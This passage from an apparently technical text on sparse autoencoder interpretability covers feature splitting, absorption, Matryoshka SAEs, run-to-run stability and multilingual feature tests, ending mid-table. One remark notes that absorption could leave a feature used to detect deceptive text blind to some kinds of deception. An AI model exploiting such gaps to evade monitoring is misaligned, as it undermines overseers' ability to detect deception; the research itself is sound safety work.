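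Suppose an activation is the sum of a bridge direction and an earthquake direction, which are perpendicular and both of length one, and the small dictionary has only a bridge feature. The squared error of its reconstruction is 1. Inserting an earthquake feature reduces the error to 0, so that feature is new to the small dictionary. If we insert a second bridge feature instead, the reconstruction includes the bridge direction twice and the error rises to 2. That feature refines something the small dictionary already has, so it should replace the old bridge feature.

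Testing every combination would take too much compute, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features whose best match was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when inserted, while more similar ones tended to increase it. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Insert every feature of the larger dictionary whose best match in the smaller one is below the threshold.
2. Link each remaining feature to all the features in the smaller dictionary that it matches.
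3. Swap each linked group as a whole, removing the old features and adding the new ones.

Leask and colleagues used this to move from a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288, doubling the size at each step. On average, both inserting new features and swapping groups improved the reconstruction. Insertions raised L0, while swaps generally lowered it. The drop suggests that the refined features represent much the same information with fewer of them active.

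In the first doubling, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features (43%) had no match in the smaller one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the stitching study for a more general figure of one third. If a dictionary that doubled in size kept all its old features and used every additional one for something new, half of its features would have no match.

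The new features carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature fires, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error was also higher there, but the gap was half as large.

### Breaking features into parts

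Some features in the larger dictionary matched several features in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active on a blue square. The nine features contain no additional information, but they are sparser, so training favours them.

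To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE treats each of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary as an activation to reconstruct. It has 2,304 features, about four of which are active for each direction. The parts it found for an Albert Einstein feature include scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Those for a feature about the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

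The parts are often enough to identify a feature. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so features in a large dictionary seem to be partly built from the features of a small one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that features are not atomic, but their decomposition is incomplete. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The parts it finds also depend on its size and sparsity, so there is no better reason to treat them as the basic units than to treat the original features that way.

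### Feature absorption

Splitting is often harmless. In one Gemma 2 dictionary, the concept "starts with L" is split into separate features for the capital and lower-case letter, and both are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more damaging change, in which a general feature remains but stops firing on particular cases. The paper studies this using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known.

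One study gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list some words with their first letters and end with an unfinished entry for a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". It trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared each probe with the most similar SAE feature. No dictionary's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

A dictionary at layer 3 shows why. One of its features fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second feature fires on forms of "short", and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. That is about a fifth of the first feature's similarity, but the second feature is about five times as active on "short" as the first is on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature usually does.

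The model relies on this contribution from the "short" feature, which had absorbed the information about the letter. Setting the feature to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe before setting the feature to zero.

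#### Why sparsity rewards it

Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and have length one. The word then produces the activation **p** + **c**, which an SAE can reconstruct perfectly in two ways:

| | Active features on "short" | L0 | Total feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | **p** at 1, **c** at 1 | 2 | 2 |
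| Absorption | (**p** + **c**)/√2 at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, and under TopK it frees a place for another feature. The main feature still fires as usual on other words starting with S, so absorption has no disadvantage there. Absorption works because "short" always starts with S. If **c** sometimes occurred without **p**, the combined feature would reconstruct those cases badly.

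Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific direction occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific one. More training data is unlikely to help, since absorption lowers the loss. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

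Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and in Gemma 2 it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. It therefore misses cases where the main features only weaken or where several features share the absorbed information.

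#### What happens to the label

Absorption makes a label misleading in a way that is hard to notice. "Starts with S" correctly describes the examples on which the main feature fires, but those examples don't show that the feature fails to fire on "short". The other feature's label will probably mention only the word "short", although the feature also represents the first letter.

Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature for deceptive text could look reliable in its examples but fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature. Setting the general feature to zero would also have no effect on the absorbed cases. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty and are far larger than those in which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption, so their general features may well have such gaps.

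### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues address absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, and the larger ones consist of the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the feature activations once, and BatchTopK chooses which ones to keep.
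2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 features alone and records the squared error.
3. It adds the contribution of the next group of features and records the error again, continuing until it has used the whole dictionary.
4. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors.

If **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

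plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead features.

For "short", suppose the smallest dictionary has the "starts with S" feature and the "short" feature comes in a later group. With separate features, the smallest dictionary reconstructs **p** but misses **c**, for a squared error of 1. If the "starts with S" feature does not activate, the smallest dictionary misses both and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so absorption now increases the total loss. If the sizes are fixed, this does not prevent absorption between two features in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other.

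The effect on Gemma 2 2B was large. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as BatchTopK on automated interpretability and, at higher L0, on preserving the model's predictions. Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. For anyone who wants to use general features as detectors, a tenfold reduction in absorption seems worth losing two percentage points of variance explained.

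Researchers still have to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and these sizes influence how general the features in each group are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will recur across runs or levels of sparsity.

### Masking tokens during training

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the training text instead of the SAE. They give each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "..." before the text enters the language model, then train the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss. They aim to break up patterns of tokens that often occur together, so that the SAE is less likely to merge their features.

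They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features. The absorption score in the table rises towards 100 as absorption falls:

| Model | L0 | Absorption score, without and with masking | Variance explained, without and with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1, 88.5 | 72.2%, 71.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | 97.4, 98.0 | 87.8%, 88.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 90.8, 94.6 | 53.5%, 53.1% |
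| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 99.0, 97.3 | 64.5%, 64.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 160 | 99.2, 99.0 | 69.9%, 71.1% |

Masking helps most in very sparse dictionaries, where absorption is worst, and worsens reconstruction only slightly. In Gemma at higher L0, it made absorption slightly worse. Masking half the tokens in Pythia raised the score to 89.6 at an L0 of 20, but lowered variance explained to 69.5%.

It is unclear why masking helps on the first-letter task. "Short" and "starts with S" occur together because they describe the same token, and masking that token removes both. Masking may help by making the surrounding context more varied, or noisier training data may help in general. The dictionaries were also small, so it is unknown whether masking helps at the larger sizes where absorption is more common.

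### Training again from another random start

Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds tests whether a feature depends on the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder weights and decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,000 features each shared 42%.

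Additional runs recover some of the missing features, but not all. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in no other run. The proportion of shared features fell as dictionaries grew or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs, since sparser dictionaries have more absorption but also share more of their features.

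Many of the unshared features have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.1 and fires on characters inside longer words. Shared features had higher scores on average, but a good score doesn't show that the same feature would appear in another run.

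#### L1 dictionaries agree more

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty share more features across runs than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
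|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

L1 dictionaries reconstruct less accurately than TopK dictionaries at a similar L0, but this does not fully explain why their features are more stable. The L1 dictionary with an L0 of 91 explains almost the same share of variance as the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 32 and still has more stable features.

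This is encouraging for the Sonnet dictionaries, which were trained with an L1 penalty. But separate runs share a smaller fraction of their features as dictionaries grow, and the largest Sonnet dictionary has 256 times as many features as the Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared. Massive activations can also make the most important features the least reproducible, which overall figures can hide.

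#### Good reconstruction comes first

A dictionary can reach good reconstruction long before its features stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of features had a strict match in that dictionary. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

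They also proved when two runs that use different amounts of data should end up with the same features. Both runs must minimise the same loss, have enough data to estimate it accurately, and reach its minimum. The minimum must also correspond to a single set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data won't make the runs agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main TopK setup on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

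### Features that change within a space that recurs

Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. They removed four times as many unstable features, because these fire less often, but this still harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

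The unstable features are not just noise, because they covered roughly the same space in each run even though single directions rarely recurred. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run explained the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main dimensions did.

For example, one run might represent a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in the first pair has a similarity above about 0.71 with any direction in the second, so no features match at a threshold slightly stricter than 0.7.

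Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly in every run, while the features for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the unstable features still span many dimensions. Their effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the width of the residual stream, compared with 80% for stable features. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable features.

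### Convenient descriptions or the model's own units

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the size that works best for a given task. If they are right, there should be many equally good dictionaries, and larger ones should keep dividing and combining the same information. Better training should not make every run learn the same features.

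Alternatively, the model may have its own units, which SAEs find imperfectly because of the sparsity rule, too little data or training that stops short of the best solution. In that case, fixing those problems should make different runs find more of the same features. The features that recur across runs should also matter most to the model's computation, and an untrained model should have few recurring features.

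Gerasimov and colleagues found support for the last two predictions. Stable features affected GPT-2's next-token predictions more than unstable ones did. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features nearly disappeared, although many features still had high detection scores. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, which automated interpretability can fail to do. This difference is hard to explain if features are only a convenience for the researcher.

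TopK runs continue to differ from one another, and larger dictionaries share fewer features. Both findings are evidence for the opposite conclusion, but neither is decisive, because larger dictionaries contain rarer features, which have fewer training examples, and training can get stuck before it reaches the best solution.

Some of the model's units may also have several dimensions, like the circles that represent weekdays and months. If so, separate runs should find the same space but different directions within it, as they did for the unstable features in GPT-2. These units would be real, but the choice of single directions to describe them would be partly arbitrary.

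Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that features are the model's own units. In the "short" example, absorption gives the lowest loss, so every well-trained SAE with an L1 penalty should learn the same combined feature and a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short". The high stability of L1 dictionaries could partly result from the penalty favoring the same solutions in every run. Determining whether a feature reflects the model or the penalty requires evidence of how the model's later layers use its direction, which comparing dictionaries cannot provide.

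## Testing whether a feature is multilingual

Changing the language of a text is a good way to tell whether a feature stands for a concept or a word. A concept feature should fire on its concept in every language the model understands, while a word feature should fire only on that word. Templeton and colleagues describe many of Sonnet's features as multilingual, but the only check they explain in detail is of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

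### One bridge in six languages

The researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and removed any English in parentheses, which would have revealed the bridge's name. They then averaged each feature's activation over the sentence, and the bridge feature had the highest average every time. Their examples are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Only Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so the feature does not depend on the English spelling.

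This is strong evidence about one feature, which had to rank above millions of others each time. Like the specificity tests on hand-picked features, it provides almost no information about the rest of the dictionary. To estimate the share of features that are multilingual, the researchers would have to pick features at random, translate the texts that activate them, and count how many of the features still fire.

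A famous landmark is also an easy case, because many languages borrow its name. The Greek sentence spells "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, and the Japanese and Korean ones give both a phonetic spelling and a translation. The Chinese and Russian sentences translate the name, so they are better evidence that the feature is multilingual. Templeton and colleagues do not report a comparison with similar texts on other subjects, such as the first sentence of a Greek article about another suspension bridge.

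### Comparing the features that fire on parallel texts

A broader test uses parallel texts, which have the same content in different languages, and measures how many of the same features fire on both. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, applied here to two sets of features, *A* and *B*, instead of two sets of passages. This Jaccard overlap is the share of all the features in either set that are in both:

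$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a researcher lists the top ten features for a concept in English and the top ten in French, and the lists share four features. Together they contain 16 different features, so the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25, although 40% of each list is shared.

Two texts can have an overlap well below 1 even if the model represents their meaning identically. In the earlier five-feature example, the French word *pont* activated the feature for French text and the feature for bridges, while the English word *bridge* activated only the feature for bridges. The overlap is 1/2, even though both words activate the same feature for their meaning.

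Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured this overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. Its sparse features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

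Features near the start and end of the model were highly language-specific, while translations shared more features in the middle. This overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet.

The baseline is essential because long texts can share many features by chance. Suppose every feature in some group fires in a given passage with probability *p*, whatever the passage is about. The expected overlap between two unrelated passages is then roughly

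$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

This is about 0.05 for short passages with *p* = 0.1, and it is 0.82 for passages long enough to raise *p* to 0.9.

In September 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the overlap between translations rose with the length of the text. To find out why, they compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last sentences, which are about as long. The last sentences tended to overlap more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Accidental firing should have affected first and last sentences equally, so the researchers think the model's representation of the meaning becomes richer as the context grows. They consider this result preliminary, but it is a good reason not to compare overlap figures for single sentences with figures for whole paragraphs.

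### Comparing the features for one concept

To test whether languages share a concept, researchers can find the features for that concept separately in each language, then compare the lists. The overlap between whole texts does not show which concepts are shared.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether grammatical features are multilingual across 23 languages. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for those 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as tense or number, they trained a classifier on activations from the middle layer. They then used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature influenced the classifier, and kept the 32 most influential features.

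For some concepts, the Jaccard overlap between languages was as high as 0.5, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Overlap was similar in the two models for most concepts, so a model does not need balanced training text to develop shared features.

Some of these features are shared by more than one concept. The sets of multilingual features for different grammatical values shared 13.9% of their members on average, and the sets for "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues expected this overlap because many languages express number and gender in the same word, as French does in *il*.

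*Qwen-Scope* applies the same idea to toxic language, using a dataset in 13 languages. For each language, the researchers used 4,000 texts to find features, half of them toxic, and kept another 1,000 for testing. They scored each feature by how much more often it fired on toxic texts than on clean ones:

$$\Delta = P(\text{fires}\mid\text{toxic}) - P(\text{fires}\mid\text{clean})$$

A feature that fires on 60% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.55. A comparison of each pair of languages at every layer found that their ten highest-scoring features overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages, especially European ones. The overlap was somewhat stronger and more consistent in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B.

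Two random lists of ten from a dictionary of 64,000 features would share only 0.0016 features on average, so chance cannot explain even a small overlap. The highest overlap to expect between languages is less obvious, so it helps to calculate the overlap within each language as well. If lists from two random halves of the English texts overlapped by only 0.6, for example, then 0.4 between English and Russian would be a high score.

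### Applying English features to other languages

Transfer is a stricter test, because researchers choose features using one language and apply them to another without any adjustment. *Qwen-Scope* takes toxicity features found in English and flags a text in another language as toxic if any of them fires on any token. Its measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall *R*, the share of toxic texts that the test flags:

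$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best layers scored above 0.90 on English. The English features also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did much worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The features transferred better in the larger model.

Half of the test texts are toxic, so a rule that flags everything gives a baseline F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. An F1 of 0.70 would therefore be weak evidence of transfer. The researchers also use the test texts to choose the best layer to report for each language, which makes the scores slightly too high.

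Poor transfer to Amharic could mean that the model represents toxicity differently in Amharic, that it barely understands the language, or that the Amharic texts are harder to classify. Researchers can narrow this down by choosing features on some Amharic texts and testing them on others. If those features work well, the problem was with the features chosen on English texts. If they also fail, the result is not evidence that the model has separate Amharic features for toxicity.

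### Changing features and watching the output

Overlap and transfer show when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it in each language. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the feature's activation while the model runs.

Brinkmann and colleagues first tested their grammar classifiers by removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend on multilingual features, but the model might not use the same information, because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves.

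The researchers therefore changed single features while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to alter a grammatical property of the translation, such as tense, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. They also had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, usually beyond the feature's normal range, and some interventions produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on the translation.

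Lindsey and colleagues separated the parts of a simple task. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified features for the operation (finding an antonym), the word's meaning and the language. They then replaced each part in turn:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.
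- They replaced the features for small size with English-derived features for heat, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the early-layer features that indicate the prompt's language, and the model answered in the new language.

These swaps are the best evidence that the same features have the same function in several languages, because features found in English produced correct words in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, although they began to have an effect at about four times in all three languages. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples where their method had succeeded, and say it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

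Even on this task, the sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words for it than on French or Chinese ones, so they describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

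### Features that belong to one language

Some features do respond mainly to a single language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, developed a method called SAE-LAPE to find them. LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy, a measure of how evenly a feature's activity is spread over languages. If a feature fires on a share *p*ₖ of the tokens in language *k*, the method divides each share by their total to get *p*′ₖ and calculates

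$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Suppose a feature fires on 30% of French tokens, 3% of Spanish tokens and 3% of Italian tokens. The normalised shares are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and the entropy is 0.57. A feature that fired equally often in all three languages would have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10.

SAE-LAPE adds two conditions. First, in at least one language, the feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts. Second, it counts as specific to one language only if its firing rate in every other language is less than half its highest rate. The French feature above meets the second condition, but if it also fired on 20% of Spanish tokens, the method would assign it to both languages.

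Andrylie and colleagues applied this to 15 languages, using public dictionaries for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B. Out of about two million features, 540 were specific to one language. These features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers.

Experiments that changed the features' activations support their language labels. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them made the model more likely to write in that language from an empty prompt, though high strengths often made the text incoherent. The researchers could also identify a text's language by counting which language's features fired most. This was almost as accurate as fastText, a standard tool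 for the task.

### Why the middle layers contain both kinds

Some studies find the most sharing in the middle layers and another finds many language-specific features there, but these results are mostly compatible because the studies count different things. SAE-LAPE considers only features that fire in nearly every text of some language. A feature for bridges or insults fires in far fewer texts, so it is excluded whether it works in one language or all of them. The 540 features therefore mostly indicate that a text is in French or Thai, or mark common patterns in the language. Finding them does not show that the model has separate French and Thai concepts, or that the rest of the two million features are multilingual.

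Both kinds of feature can also be active on the same token. On *pont*, one feature indicates the language and another the meaning, and a model needs both to answer in French.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found a similar arrangement without using SAEs. It repeated the antonym study with individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons for the concept in the question were in the early and middle layers, while neurons for the language were spread through the whole model, with a large peak in the final layers.

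Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether this arrangement depends on English. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and measured the entropy of each feature across languages. Average entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features do not require English as a common language. In a four-layer model, entropy was about the same in every layer, so the pattern may appear only in deeper models.

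#### When the model settles on a language

The order in which content and language take effect also explains why the middle layers contain both. Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied this order with activation patching in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another. They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

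As a control, they copied a vector from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, the effect cannot depend on the content. In Gemma 3 4B, both switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, only the vector for the right content helped. On a reading-comprehension task, it raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the vector from a different question left accuracy near chance, at about 26%. Non-English output languages mostly took effect much later. The order was the same in all three models:

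| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The middle layer of one of these models is therefore near the point where content becomes available, but before the model has settled on a specific non-English language. This makes it a reasonable place to train a dictionary when looking for multilingual features, although nobody has run this test on Sonnet.

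An SAE may not represent every language signal as a few features. Copying whole vectors into Gemma put 76–97% of outputs into English, but changing three to seven hand-checked language features per layer left the figure at 0–5%. The top 50 features accounted for 80% of the direction that separates the two prompts at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15, where the switch to English begins. For closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, 50 features captured 91–95% of the difference at layers 24 and 25, but changing the selected features did not change the output language.

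This does not contradict the successful steering by Andrylie and colleagues, who changed many features at every token and in several layers, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one layer at one token. Qian and Scherrer also warn that the Qwen and Llama dictionaries reconstructed the last token too poorly for a fair test.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) chooses which layers to steer by comparing shared and language-specific signals. For each language, it subtracts the average activations of all other languages from that language's average, then calculates the correlations between the resulting vectors. The share *f* of the variation that lies along the vectors' main common direction measures how much the languages have in common, and 1 − *f* measures how distinct they are. Steering the output language worked best in layers where *f* was near one half.

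### Confounds and how to control for them

**Shared names and loanwords** can make a feature for a word look like a feature for a concept. The simplest control is to describe the thing without naming it, for example as "the red suspension bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay", and to include languages that use unrelated words in the description. Lindsey and colleagues found the same key features active in translated prompts that had no tokens in common, so shared words cannot explain those results.

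Script usually changes along with language, but Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses this to change the script while keeping the meaning the same. Hindi and Urdu are less suitable because they differ in vocabulary as well as script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) also compares Cyrillic Serbian with Russian, which changes the language but not the script, and uses paraphrases to measure the effect of wording alone.

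Some features that seem specific to a language may instead be specific to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also uses SAE-LAPE, and concludes that these models encode script more than linguistic structure. In the study by Andrylie and colleagues, Thai, Hindi and Korean were each the only language included that used its script, so a feature for Thai letters would have counted as a feature for Thai. A feature for Cyrillic letters would have counted as shared, because the study included both Russian and Bulgarian.

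Script cannot fully explain the poor transfer in *Qwen-Scope*, since transfer was good to Russian, which also uses a different alphabet from English. How a model splits words into tokens may matter too. Harrasse and colleagues found that even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of five languages often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the model's first few layers then had to reassemble.

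**The language mix of the SAE's training text** affects which features it learns, and therefore which can be compared. Suppose an English text and its French translation share 20 features, and each also has 20 of its own, for an overlap of 20/60 = 0.33. An SAE trained almost entirely on English might never learn the 20 features specific to the French text. The overlap would then be 20/40 = 0.50, even though the model had not changed. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, so their results could have this bias, although they did check that the SAEs reconstructed other languages well.

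The best control is to train two dictionaries that differ only in the language of their training text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia for each set of dictionaries. In Gemma, the multilingual dictionaries were better on every measure of steering, including whether the model wrote in the intended language and how well it translated. The gains in Llama were smaller. Steering is only an indirect test of overlap, but the results show that the language of the training text matters.

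Labels written in English can miss what a feature does in other languages. If the strongest examples are all in English, a label such as "bridges" does not show whether the feature also fires on *pont*. For the language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, the descriptions had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the lower recall to basing the descriptions on the strongest examples, which often came from one or a few languages. One feature that SAE-LAPE assigned to Turkish also fired on verb endings in Romance languages, and one assigned to Japanese fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words.

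Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing features based on their activations on parallel texts, without reading the labels. They can then show the label writer examples from every language and score the description separately in each language.

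## Testing whether a feature is abstract and whether the model uses it

A feature that fires on the same concept across languages has passed one test of abstraction, because translation changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning. An abstract feature should also fire when a text paraphrases the concept, gives an example of it without naming it, or discusses it in general terms. If the model can process images, the feature should fire on a picture of the concept too. It should not fire on inputs that look similar but lack the concept. This last test rules out features that fire on everything, while the others rule out features that fire only on one exact phrase.

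Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found both kinds of failure in Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the chance that a random text with some property scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space.

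### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in computer programs, where it is usually clear whether something is correct. They began with a short Python function that should return the sum of its two arguments, "left" and "right". Its last line has a bug and adds "left" and "rihgt" instead. One feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary fired almost continuously from the misspelt name onwards.

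This could be a feature for Python errors, for misspellings, for misspelt variables or for programming errors in general. Further inputs separated these possibilities:

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | yes | it responds only to Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English walking directions | no | it responds to any typo |
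| Python code that divides 1 by 0 | yes | it responds only to misspelt names |
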